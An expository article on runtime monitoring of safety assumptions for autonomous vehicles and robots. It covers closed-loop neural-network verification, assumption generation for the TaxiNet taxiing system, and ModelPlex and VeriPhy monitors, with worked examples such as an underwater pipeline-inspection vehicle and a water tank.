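# Runtime monitoring of safety assumptions in autonomous systems: from yes-or-no guarantees to probabilities

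## Guarantees that hold only under assumptions

Runtime monitoring of safety assumptions checks, while an autonomous vehicle or robot operates, whether the assumptions behind a proof of its safety still hold. Engineers produce the proof beforehand, using a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. The model makes many assumptions, for instance that sensor errors stay within a certain limit, or that the machine turns as sharply as the equations predict. If one of these assumptions fails during operation, the proof no longer guarantees that the machine is safe.

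The US defence research agency DARPA built a research programme, *Assured Autonomy*, around this problem. The programme aimed at "continual assurance", in which engineers provisionally assure a system's safety at design time, then monitor and update that assurance as the system and its environment change. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still start from the observation that verification rests on design-time models and assumptions, while nobody can fully anticipate the environments that the machines will meet.

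### The control loop

An autonomous system acts in a loop. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write one turn of the loop, at time t, as four equations:

- Sensing: oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ)
- Perception: ŝₜ = h(oₜ)
- Control: uₜ = π(ŝₜ)
- Dynamics: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

The *state* sₜ consists of the physical quantities relevant to the machine's behaviour, such as a car's position, speed, heading and distance to the vehicle in front. The *observation* oₜ is the output of the sensors, such as a camera image or a laser scan, and it depends on both the state and the environment eₜ (light, fog, dust in the water). Perception software turns the observation into an estimate ŝₜ of the state, the controller π computes an action uₜ from the estimate, and the dynamics f determine the next state. Some authors treat sensing and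 perception as one step and call the resulting estimate the observation.

A perception error affects later observations because a wrong estimate leads to a wrong action, which changes the system's state and therefore what its sensors pick up next. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes how small estimation errors can grow this way as they pass through planning and control.

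A *safety property* is a true-or-false condition on how the state develops over time. In the simplest kind, the system must never enter a given set of unsafe states. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) gives the example of a car that must keep its lane. If the lane has width L and the car is at distance d from its centre, the unsafe states are those with |d| ≥ L/2. People also use "safety" to mean resistance to attack or how a machine comes across to those around it (*Science of Safe AI*, workshop report, 2025), but proofs about vehicles mostly concern states.

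### A vehicle that follows a pipeline

Several studies of assumption monitoring use the same uncrewed underwater vehicle, which follows a pipeline along the sea floor and inspects it for cracks with a side-looking sonar. The vehicle comes from a challenge problem in DARPA's programme. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) count the vehicle as safe at a given moment if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe, the range of the sonar, for the next 30 seconds.

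Its state consists of a position in the plane, a heading, a speed and four other variables obtained by fitting a linear model to the vehicle's behaviour. The observation consists of an estimated range to the pipe and an estimated heading relative to it. If p is the true distance and θ the true heading, the model gives the range as p / cos θ and the heading as θ + d·u, where u is the turn the controller has just commanded and d is an unknown number between −0.1 and 1.5. The term d·u represents the lag of the heading estimate while the vehicle turns. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) computes a new command from these two estimates every two seconds, so safety over 30 seconds depends on about fifteen successive commands.

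In the test scenario, the vehicle starts 12 to 22 metres from the pipe, heads towards it at an angle of 5 to 25 degrees, and must turn sharply left before it comes within 10 metres. There is a 33% chance that a fin sticks and limits how fast the vehicle can turn. The team recorded 194 runs.

All of these runs were simulated. The "real" vehicle is a detailed physics simulator, and the proof uses a much simpler set of equations. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022), which covers the same inspection task, explains that the simulator runs too slowly to produce large amounts of data, so the researchers fitted a partly linear model and trained their controllers on that. Because the "real" vehicle is simulated, the experimenters know its true distance to the pipe at every moment and can check a monitor's output against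 it. But the results are direct evidence only about the step from a simple model to a detailed one, and they apply only indirectly to the sea.

*Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a position paper by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, describes a fuller version of the mission, in which the vehicle also carries a forward-looking sonar and has to steer around obstacles without losing the pipe. Its three learned components are an obstacle detector, a network that finds the pipe in the sonar image, and the controller.

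### What a proof covers

Testing covers the runs that someone has tried, while formal verification aims to cover every behaviour that the model of the system allows. Whether a steering command is dangerous depends on where the vehicle is and how it moves, so checking the neural network alone is not enough. *Closed-loop verification* therefore proves a property of the controller, physical system and sensors together, as they interact over time.

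One tool for this is *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and Alur, 2018), which Ruchkin's team used for the pipeline mission. The sigmoid function, a smooth S-shaped curve, solves a quadratic differential equation, so Verisig can rewrite a whole network built from sigmoids as a hybrid system, a model that mixes continuous equations with discrete switches. It then joins this model to the equations of the vehicle, and a reachability program computes a set that contains every state the combined model can reach. If no unsafe state lies in that set, the combined model is safe.

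The computed set is usually larger than the true one, so a positive result can be trusted if the model is accurate, but a negative result is ambiguous. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore define verification as returning "true" only when the algorithm has established the property, and "false" in every other case, whether it found a counterexample, the uncertainty was too great or it ran out of time.

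The guarantee also depends on the model resembling the real machine. Cleaveland et al. mention earlier work on a small autonomous racing car, in which controllers that were verified in simulation performed poorly in the real world.

### From the model to the world

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the connection between proof and machine a precise form. They consider four things at once: a real system w, the environment e that it meets in operation, a model m, and the material x that engineers used at design time, such as training data and calibration logs. An *abstract guarantee* Ĝ is a property of the model and the design material (m, x). An *operational guarantee* G is a property of the real system in its environment (w, e), and observation could prove it false. An *assumption* A is a condition on all four together. With ⊨ for "satisfies",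 the central relation is:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

In words, if the model has the property and the assumption linking the model to the world is true, then the real system has the property too. For the underwater vehicle, Ĝ is the result that the modelled vehicle keeps its distance from the pipe. The assumption A is, roughly, that the real vehicle is in a state the proof covers and that it moves and measures as the model predicts, within stated error bounds. G is the claim an operator cares about. A conditional guarantee is a proved claim like this one, which applies to the real system only while its assumptions hold.

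Li and colleagues require that an assumption can turn out false, so they excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", which nothing would clearly violate. A usable assumption that involves all four elements is that observations during operation follow the same statistical distribution as the data engineers used to train and calibrate the system.

The formula's implication runs only from A to G, so when A is false, the vehicle may be safe or in danger. An assumption can fail harmlessly. If the obstacle detector misjudges distances while there is no obstacle nearby and none reported, the mistake does not affect the steering. The assumptions also describe only the conditions under which a cautious algorithm could complete a proof, and the vehicle may well be safe in many others. By the same logic, a mission that ends well is no evidence that every assumption held. Li and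 colleagues call an assumption a "necessary condition", which could mislead, because it is necessary for the proof to apply to the machine but not for the machine to be safe.

A system can stay safe even when its assumptions fail, and how often it does has to be measured. Ruchkin and colleagues found that the vehicle in the pipeline scenario stayed safe in 6% of the cases where the assumptions failed. In their other case study, a simulated car that must build up speed to climb a hill, it was 18%. They call assumptions *safety-relevant* when violating them usually leads to a safety violation, and both sets do well by that measure. But the pipeline scenario begins with the vehicle heading for the edge of the safe zone, sometimes with a jammed fin. On a less demanding mission, the vehicle would presumably stay safe more often when the assumptions fail.

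### Why learned perception resists checking in advance

Engineers monitor assumptions at runtime largely because they cannot confirm all of them before launch. The main reason they cannot is learned perception, meaning neural networks trained on examples to interpret images or sonar. The proof needs a bound on the perception error, but data sheets don't include one. Miao and colleagues studied a cruise-control system that relies on two widely used vision networks, one for detecting vehicles and one for finding lanes. Neither has an error specification, and their errors depend on light and weather in complicated ways. In one simulated scene in bad weather, the detector missed the vehicle ahead.

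*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes what it would take to prove the bound instead. The method separates the controller and dynamics from perception, and computes the weakest assumption about the perception outputs that keeps the first part safe. A proof would then have to show that perception always satisfies this assumption. According to the paper, that step is infeasible because the network is too complex and because the sensor and the random environment are hard to describe mathematically. In the loop equations above, it would require writing down g, the function from a physical scene to an image. The paper proposes checking the network's outputs against the assumption during operation instead.

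The proof for the underwater vehicle also relies on an assumption about perception. In their position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues report that the perception network was too complex to include in the verification model, so they assumed that its distance and heading readings are accurate to within an error bound. According to *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024), most tools for verifying neural networks target classification and have trouble with tasks such as object detection and mapping, and the uncertainties of underwater data add to the difficulty.

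Engineers can still estimate an error bound from data. Miao's team trained a model that takes a perception output and returns the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the most dangerous state in the set. In 45 simulated driving scenarios where the uncorrected system had violated safety, the correction kept the car safe in 33. The team attributes the remaining failures to learned sets that did not match the network's actual behaviour, so the corrected system's safety depended on a new assumption that sometimes failed.

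A bound derived from data is also reliable only to the extent that the data match the mission. Peper and colleagues stress that learned vision is vulnerable to *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which engineers collected the data and those in operation. For the pipeline vehicle, more dust in the water than expected may degrade the sonar images. A strong current is a separate problem because it changes how the vehicle responds to commands, which undermines the assumption about its dynamics.

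Researchers often do not write such assumptions down, and nobody can monitor an assumption that nobody has stated. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published from 2014 to 2024. They sorted the assumptions by type, and 53.8% of the labels concerned modelling while 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare. Some of the imbalance may come from the sorting, since they acknowledge that their broad label "system abstraction" may include assumptions that belonged under sensing or perception. They also caution that papers may omit assumptions that engineers of deployed systems do specify.

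### What an operator can know

A *runtime monitor* is a program that reads a system's observations during operation and reports on a property or an assumption. Strictly speaking, a monitor cannot check the underwater vehicle's safety property directly, because the property concerns the next 30 seconds. Zheng and colleagues point out that many verified properties depend on future behaviour or hidden physical states, so no monitor can evaluate them directly. A monitor can check the assumptions instead, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines runtime monitoring as assessing whether the assumptions behind a deployment remain valid.

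The assumptions also involve quantities that the vehicle cannot observe directly. Whether the sonar reading is within its error bound depends on the true distance to the pipe, which the vehicle can only estimate during a mission, using its own sensors and software. *Science of Safe AI* identifies this lack of ground truth as the limitation of runtime monitoring.

So an operator who knew that every assumption held could rely on the proof, and one who knew that an assumption had failed would have to look for other grounds to continue, or hand over to a backup controller, a simpler and trusted one. In practice the operator knows neither. Monitors have usually answered with a yes or a no all the same; *CUBICS* (2026) notes that they typically report a constraint as violated or not violated, without a quantified confidence. The position paper by Ruchkin and colleagues proposes to estimate the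 probability that the assumptions hold, given the observations so far. If the proof is sound and A includes everything it relies on, then whenever A is true the system is safe, and it follows that

P(A | o₁, …, oₙ) ≤ P(G | o₁, …, oₙ)

The probability of the assumptions is then a lower bound on the probability of safety. However, a monitor only estimates this probability, and an estimate that is too high may not be a valid lower bound. The operator of the pipeline vehicle has a proof about a model, a stream of sonar readings and the monitors' outputs. What can the operator conclude from these about the next 30 seconds? When does a probability support a better decision than a yes or no?

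## Verifying the system and writing down its assumptions

Engineers discover some of a proof's assumptions while verifying the system. They find the starting states and parameter values for which a tool can prove the model safe, and record those as an assumption. They have to work out the rest by asking how the machine could differ from the model. Ruchkin and colleagues found that their proofs depended on the system's starting state, the equations for its motion, and the relation between its sensor readings and its true state.

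### Computing the reachable states

The hill-climbing car mentioned earlier is a small enough example to follow in full. It gains its speed by first backing up the opposite slope. With position p, velocity v and an acceleration command u between −1 and 1, the model is:

- pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + vₖ
- vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + 0.0015 uₖ − 0.0025 cos(3pₖ)

The car starts at rest between p = −0.6 and p = −0.4, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons computes u.

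Verisig has to find every command the network could give for a whole range of positions and velocities. A neuron with weighted input x outputs σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Ivanov and colleagues introduce an artificial time t and define g(t) = σ(tx). This function equals 1/2 at t = 0 for every x, equals σ(x) at t = 1, and in between obeys

dg/dt = x · g · (1 − g)

Following this equation for one unit of artificial time therefore gives the neuron's output. Verisig does this for all the neurons in a layer at once, then moves to the next layer, resets t to 0 and computes the new weighted inputs. After the last layer, the command enters the car's equations and the cycle starts again. The program Flow* then computes the reachable set for the whole loop.

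### Dividing the starting states into boxes

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) points out that the size of the starting set strongly affects how far the computed set exceeds the true one. The car's network gives large negative commands from the left end of the starting range and small ones further right. A single computation for the whole range would have to enclose all of these behaviours, and its approximation errors would become large.

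Ivanov's team therefore cut the range into 13 intervals and verified each one separately. The car had to reach the top with a total reward of at least 90. Reaching the top adds 100 to the reward, and every acceleration subtracts a little. Twelve intervals passed, each after 8 to 24 minutes of computing. The proof failed for the interval from −0.60 to −0.59, and the team then found a counterexample there, in which a car starting at −0.6 gets a reward of only 88. They suspect that few training runs had started from that end of the range.

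With more variables, the number of boxes grows quickly. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) studies a neural network that steers one aircraft away from another. The other aircraft can start anywhere on a circle around the first. A single box around that circle would also contain its centre, where the two aircraft collide, so no proof could succeed. The paper fixes both speeds and divides the remaining starting states into 198,764 cells. Each cell is a separate problem, so computers can work on many in parallel, and a cell that fails can be split into smaller cells and tried again.

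Ruchkin and colleagues turn this procedure into a way of producing assumptions. They lay a grid over the starting states and the unknown parameters of the model together. Optionally, they simulate the model first to discard boxes that are plainly unsafe. They then verify each remaining box, and the assumption is the union of the boxes B₁, …, Bₘ that passed:

A = B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₘ

For their version of the car, which has noisy sensors, the boxes span the starting position and two noise parameters. For the underwater vehicle, they span the distance to the pipe and the heading, and the proof has to hold for every possible lag d in the heading estimate.

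A box outside the union may still be safe, since failing to prove it safe does not show that it is unsafe. Another way to find the safe starting states is to compute backwards from the unsafe states to find which states could lead to them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) recommends this backward computation for finding where safety is guaranteed in general, and forward computation for checking a given set of starting states. Verifying a grid of boxes forwards can also show where safety is guaranteed, but only at the resolution of the grid.

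### Wide and narrow assumptions

Engineers want the assumption to cover as many real situations as possible, but every situation they add makes the proof harder. A proof that assumes perfect sensors may be easy, but real sensors always have some noise, so a monitor would report a violation almost all the time and its alarms would be of little use for detecting danger. Covering more noise, more kinds of motion or more starting states adds parameters to the model, and the computed sets may grow until no proof succeeds.

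Ruchkin and colleagues dealt with this by starting from simple models they could verify and extending them step by step for as long as the proofs still worked. The lag d is one such extension.

They also give a bound that shows what is at stake. Let e₁ be an upper limit on the probability that a real run is safe when the model cannot produce that run. Let e₂ be the corresponding limit for runs that the model can produce but that violate the assumption. Then

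P(safe | the model or the assumption fails) ≤ e₁ + e₂

If both numbers are small, a violation is a good warning of danger. A model that is too simple raises e₁ because many harmless runs fall outside it, and an assumption that is too narrow raises e₂. Engineers can estimate the left-hand side only from runs with known outcomes, which is how the team got the 6% and 18% reported earlier for its two systems.

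### Which violations matter

Verified boxes cover the starting states and parameters, but a proof about a whole mission also depends on components that the model leaves out or simplifies. In their position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues look for these dependencies with *assumption effect analysis*, which they adapted from hazard analysis, the standard method of tracing how component failures lead to accidents. The engineer takes each assumption in turn, supposes that it is false, and works out under what conditions this could lead to a safety violation. The paper does this for six assumptions from the full pipeline mission, in which the vehicle must also avoid obstacles:

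| | Assumption | When a violation matters |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The vehicle's true state is among the initial states that passed verification | Always |
| A2 | The vehicle moves as the dynamics model predicts | Always |
| A3 | The obstacle detector's distance error stays within a bound | When it reports an obstacle |
| A4 | The errors in range and heading to the pipe stay within bounds | Always |
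| A5 | The detector misses no obstacle | When it reports none |
| A6 | The detector reports no obstacle that is not there | When it reports one |

The last column follows from how the controller works. The controller uses the distance to an obstacle only if the detector reports one, so A3 is irrelevant otherwise. A missed obstacle is possible only when the detector reports nothing, and a false alarm only when it reports an obstacle. A false alarm can matter because the vehicle might lose the pipe while steering around a nonexistent obstacle.

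Let D stand for "the detector currently reports an obstacle". The proof then applies if

A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ [(¬D ∧ A5) ∨ (D ∧ A3 ∧ A6)]

The formula printed in the position paper swaps A5 and A6, which contradicts the paper's own reasoning and would be dangerous in a real monitor. The paper defines A6 as D ⇒ (true distance < δ), where δ is a fixed distance, so A6 is true whenever D is false. Under the printed formula, a vehicle heading for an obstacle that its detector had missed would therefore satisfy every condition.

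The simplest alternative is to require all six assumptions all the time. According to Ruchkin and colleagues, this would often give a much lower confidence than necessary. But in this example, the gain from distinguishing the two cases comes entirely from A3. If A5 is written in the same style as A6, as (true distance < δ) ⇒ D, it is automatically true whenever the detector reports an obstacle. Requiring both A5 and A6 at all times then does not lower the confidence further.

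### Splitting an assumption into parts that can be monitored

A single monitor for the whole formula would be hard to build, because the formula involves the vehicle's motion, two sonars and several pieces of software. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore split an assumption A into parts A₁, …, Aₙ, each of which some available technique can monitor, and join them in a formula ψ such that

ψ(A₁, …, Aₙ) ⇒ A

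Because ψ implies A, the probability of ψ is at most the probability of A, so a correct estimate for the parts cannot overstate the probability that the whole holds. The formula ψ can use "or" as well as "and". For example, if a vehicle has two sensors and either one is enough, the proof needs only one of them to work.

The split usually follows the machine's components. A1 concerns the vehicle's physical state, so the position paper divides it into A1o, about the true distance and size of an obstacle, and A1p, about the true distance and heading to the pipe. The forward sonar and the obstacle detector provide evidence on A1o, while the side sonar and the pipe detector provide evidence on A1p.

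Assumptions about the same component tend to fail together. In murky water, a blurred sonar image can make the detector miss an obstacle, report a false one or give a meaningless distance. The position paper therefore recommends monitoring A1o, A3, A5 and A6 together.

Splitting an assumption can also exclude cases that the proof shows are safe. Suppose a vehicle close to the pipe is safe only if it heads away, while one further off is safe at most headings. To exclude the unsafe combinations, separate limits on distance and heading would also have to exclude many safe ones. In their experiments on the underwater vehicle, Ruchkin and colleagues kept distance and heading in one assumption and put the vehicle's motion and measurements in another.

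### Generating an assumption about perception

So far the engineers have chosen the bound on perception errors, as in A4. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* derives the requirement from the rest of the system instead. Its example is TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps a plane on the centre line of a taxiway. The network uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the line and its heading relative to it. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

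Păsăreanu and her co-authors model the controller and the plane as a machine with finitely many states. In the coarsest version, distance and heading each have three possible values, and the controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. The authors first check that the plane is safe if perception is perfect, which rules out faults in the controller. They then let perception output anything at all, and compute the weakest assumption as follows:

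1. Mark every state in which the plane has left the taxiway or turned too far.
2. Work backwards, and also mark each state from which the plane reaches a marked one whatever perception outputs next.
3. Merge the states that an observer of the chosen signals cannot tell apart, and mark a merged state if any of its members is marked.
4. Allow any sequence that the modelled system never produces, since it cannot do harm.
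5. Delete the marked states. The remaining machine accepts the sequences of outputs that keep the plane safe.

The resulting assumption is much smaller than the system it comes from. In the coarsest version, the controller and plane together have 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 possible distances, the system has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

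The assumption tolerates many errors. For example, when the plane is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, three of the nine possible outputs are acceptable, although only one is correct. In the model, all three make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command in that position. Developers can test a network against such rules image by image, and the industrial partner used them to help work out requirements for the network.

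These rules refer to the plane's true position, which is unknown during operation, so the method also generates an assumption about the estimates alone. This works because the modelled plane starts from a known position and moves deterministically, so the estimates determine its commands and therefore its path. The monitor thus relies on the real plane moving as the model predicts. An assumption that uses less information is also stricter, and for some systems it would reject every sequence of estimates.

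The guarantee covers any network and any weather, because the analysis puts no limit on how wrong the estimates can be. But the plane must stop or enter another safe mode whenever the network breaks the assumption. In calculations for two versions of TaxiNet, the probability of this approaches 1 as taxiing continues, though more slowly for the more accurate version. In the lecture slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu describes the monitor as safe but notes that it prevents the system from operating.

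### Replacing perception by measured error rates

The same group also tried a less pessimistic approach. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network by a table of probabilities. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the plane's true position, and counted how often each true state s led to each estimate ŝ:

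α(s, ŝ) = (images of s that the network classified as ŝ) / (all images of s)

The network recognised a plane heading left in 95.7% of cases, one heading straight in 67.5%, and one heading right in only 51.6%. Combining these rates with the models of the controller and the plane gives a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. PRISM, a program for analysing such chains, can calculate the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway or turns too far within N steps. For 30 steps, the calculation took less than a tenth of a second.

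They also added a check on the network's internal activity, using patterns that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. On those images, heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, and the calculated probability of an accident fell.

The output is a probability of failure, whereas the worst-case analysis gives only a condition that perception must meet. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a condition does not show how safe the system is if perception fails to meet it. However, the probability depends on new assumptions. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples of the conditions the plane will meet, and that these conditions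 do not change. In her slides, Păsăreanu answers the objection that the images may not be representative by saying the system should be safe "at least in this average case". That is a reasonable minimum, but it does not ensure that a plane is safe in unusual weather.

The chain also draws a new error at every step, whereas successive images from a moving plane look much alike. The model allows ten attempts at a usable image. If each attempt fails independently with probability 17.9%, the probability that all ten fail is about 3 in 100 million, but in fog the ten images would probably fail together.

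The table also has sampling error, because it comes from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the probability of an accident, but could not get beyond four steps in two hours of computing. For these intervals, they also treated any error absent from their data as impossible, though it might only be rare.

Watson and colleagues address one of these weaknesses by making a separate table for each condition. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones, so a single table for both describes neither well. They then calculate the probability of an accident for a sequence of conditions, such as bright, dark, bright, and can bound that probability even when the order is unknown.

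Their method can also run in the other direction and produce an assumption. Let b be a list that gives, for each state, the probability of an accident when the plane starts there, and let x be the probabilities of the possible starting states. If engineers accept a risk of at most ε, the weakest condition on the start is

x · b ≤ ε

This plays the same role as the union of verified boxes, but it allows a stated amount of risk instead of none.

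### What published proofs leave unstated

The survey by Li and colleagues gives an idea of how often researchers write assumptions down in a form that someone could check. It covers 104 papers (43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance), which contain 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety is the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee labels. The most common assumption labels are the choice of mathematical description (35.5%) and the accuracy of the model (14.3%).

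Sensing and perception together account for the 8.5% mentioned earlier. Perception assumptions are even rarer behind safety guarantees than behind guarantees of performance or feasibility, although missing an obstacle is an obvious way for a vehicle to become unsafe. An explicit sensing assumption can be simple. One surveyed paper assumes that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, which a monitor could check by counting.

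Most papers treat a neural network like any other function in the model, so a reader cannot tell which of its properties the proof needs. Many guarantees of safety and robustness also hold only for certain starting states. Li and colleagues ask authors to say so clearly, because two methods that both count as "robust" may cover different situations.

The team also tried to write each assumption as a formula and recorded the language elements it needed. Probabilities, distributions and statistical quantities made up 14.1% of the 2,299 elements they counted. The share of assumptions that involve probability may be higher, since a typical formula contains about five elements and most are basic ones such as variables and arithmetic. Still, the team found that authors often express uncertainty as a fixed bound, such as a maximum sensor error, without stating how likely the error is to exceed it.

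## Monitoring assumptions with yes-or-no verdicts

An assumption stated as a fixed bound is either true or false at any moment, so the obvious monitor for it returns a yes-or-no verdict. Even if the machine cannot measure the bounded quantity directly, a monitor can compare successive measurements and check whether the model could have produced them.

### Turning a proof into a check on measurements

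Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive such a check from the safety proof itself. Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. It holds at most m litres, the current level is x, and at least once every ε seconds a controller sets the flow f, which is positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains. The model allows any flow with

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

The upper limit is the flow that would fill the tank in exactly ε seconds. The level changes at the rate f until the next decision.

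Let α stand for one cycle, meaning the controller's choice and the change in level that follows, and α* for any number of cycles in a row. In the logic that Mitsch and Platzer use, [α]ψ means that ψ is true after every possible run of α, and ⟨α⟩ψ means that it is true after at least one. The safety theorem is

φ → [α*]ψ

where the starting condition φ and the safety property ψ both require a level between 0 and m. Engineers can prove it with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

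Monitoring ψ directly would be useless, because once the level exceeds m the tank has already overflowed. The ModelPlex monitor checks instead whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous measurements to the current ones. With x for the previous values and x⁺ for the current ones, this condition is

⟨α⟩(x = x⁺)

A program could not evaluate this formula quickly, since it contains a differential equation and an open choice of flow. KeYmaera X therefore simplifies it before the system starts. It solves the differential equation, fills in the measured flow and time, and drops every condition that it can prove to be always true. What remains is arithmetic on measured values:

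−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

In words, the controller chose a permitted flow, the new level is what that flow would produce in the elapsed time t⁺, the level was never negative, and the controller ran on time.

If the first measured state satisfies φ and every pair of successive states passes this check, then the latest state is safe. This is because a run of α links the two states in each passing pair, these runs join into a single run of α*, and the safety theorem covers every run of α*. In the relation between model and world given earlier, the monitor replaces the assumption A with a formula that a computer can evaluate.

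*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines such a monitor as one that returns true only if the observed step is consistent with the model. A verdict of "false", like any failed assumption, does not by itself mean danger.

### Noise, size and cost

The equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ assumes perfect sensors, so for a real tank, engineers add the expected errors to the model and prove that the larger model is safe. If the sensor can be wrong by up to u, the controller has to treat a reading xₛ as if the true level were xₛ + u. The monitor then accepts a step if some true levels within the error bounds would explain it. The proof now assumes that the sensor error never exceeds u. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to such sensor errors and to actuators that do not carry out commands exactly.

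ModelPlex can also produce a smaller *controller monitor*, which checks only the command, before it reaches the valve. In a simulated run with a decision every 2 seconds, the controller commanded too much inflow at 4 seconds. The controller monitor rejected the command and the tank drained instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, the command was acceptable, but an extra inflow of 0.05 raised the level. The full model monitor detected this at 14 seconds, but the controller monitor would have missed it.

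These checks take little computation during operation, because the time to evaluate a formula grows in proportion to its length. The controller monitor has 12 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators for the tank, 78 for an adaptive cruise control, 108 for a ground robot and 163 for a system that enforces speed limits. Deriving these monitors beforehand took between 0.3 and 23.4 seconds on an ordinary computer. Full model monitors can be much larger. An older version of the tool produced one with 19,850 operators for the speed-limit system. In 2016, the newer version could not yet handle every kind of differential equation that full model monitors need.

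### A robot that has to stop in time

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a small wheeled robot that must not hit an obstacle in front of it. In the model, the robot stops as soon as it receives the command. This is a fair simplification at low speed, since the real robot needs only about 2.5 cm to stop, and its distance readings allow for this margin.

The robot's top speed is 25 cm/s and a control cycle lasts at most 0.22 seconds, so it covers at most 0.22 × 25 = 5.5 cm before it can decide again. If d is the measured distance, the controller monitor accepts a new speed v⁺ when

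(d ≥ 5.5 cm and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ 25 cm/s) or v⁺ = 0

A second check, on the physical world, runs after the robot has moved. With v for the speed it was driving at, t⁺ for the elapsed time and d⁺ for the new distance, the condition is

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ 0.22 s and d⁺ ≥ v · (0.22 s − t⁺)

Suppose the robot measures 6 cm and the controller commands full speed. The command passes because 6 cm is more than 5.5 cm. After 0.2 seconds the robot has covered 5 cm and measures 1 cm. The physical check requires a reading of at least 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 cm, so this reading passes too. At this distance, the controller monitor accepts only a stop. But if someone had pushed a box towards the robot and the new reading were 0.3 cm, the physical check would fail, because obstacles in the model stand still.

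Sensor noise would constantly violate the exact equation of motion, d⁺ = d − v·t⁺. Bohrer and colleagues use the looser inequality because it is enough for the safety proof. It also allows harmless deviations. A reading that drops from 60 to 40 cm within one cycle contradicts the model, but the robot still has plenty of room and the check passes.

They tested the monitors on a real robot that started 75 cm from an obstacle. One version of its controller was designed to jump to full speed close to the obstacle, and the monitor overrode it. The backup took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. Each cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly spent reading the distance sensor.

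A car cannot be treated as stopping at once. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, verify the following distance that the rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety prescribe for self-driving cars. Let v₁ be the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the car in front, ρ the reaction time, a the greatest acceleration, b₁ the braking that the rear car is sure to achieve and b₂ the hardest braking possible for the front car. The safe distance is

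v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + ρa)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

or zero if this is negative. (The printed formula omits the ρ² in the second term, which the units require.) If both cars drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b₁ = 4 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s², the distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. Strauss and Mitsch also run ModelPlex monitors inside a driving simulator, where they measure how well the simulated cars agree with the model.

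A verified formula can still give a wrong result when a computer rounds its numbers. Bohrer and colleagues therefore represent each quantity by two whole numbers, a lower and an upper bound on its true value. If two of these ranges overlap, comparing them gives "unknown", which their program treats as a failed check.

### Inconclusive verdicts

The monitors above judge one cycle at a time, but many requirements concern a whole mission, which is another reason besides rounding for an "unknown" verdict. After a finite number of observations, a monitor can report such a requirement as true if every possible continuation satisfies it, and as false if every continuation violates it. Otherwise it must report "inconclusive". Specialists call this set of answers a three-valued verdict.

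Some requirements can only get one of the two definite answers. "The sensor error always stays below 2 metres" becomes false the first time the error reaches 2 metres, but it cannot become true while the mission continues. Safety proofs typically rest on assumptions of this form, so a "yes" from their monitors means that no violation has been detected so far. By contrast, "The vehicle eventually reaches the dock" can become true but never false.

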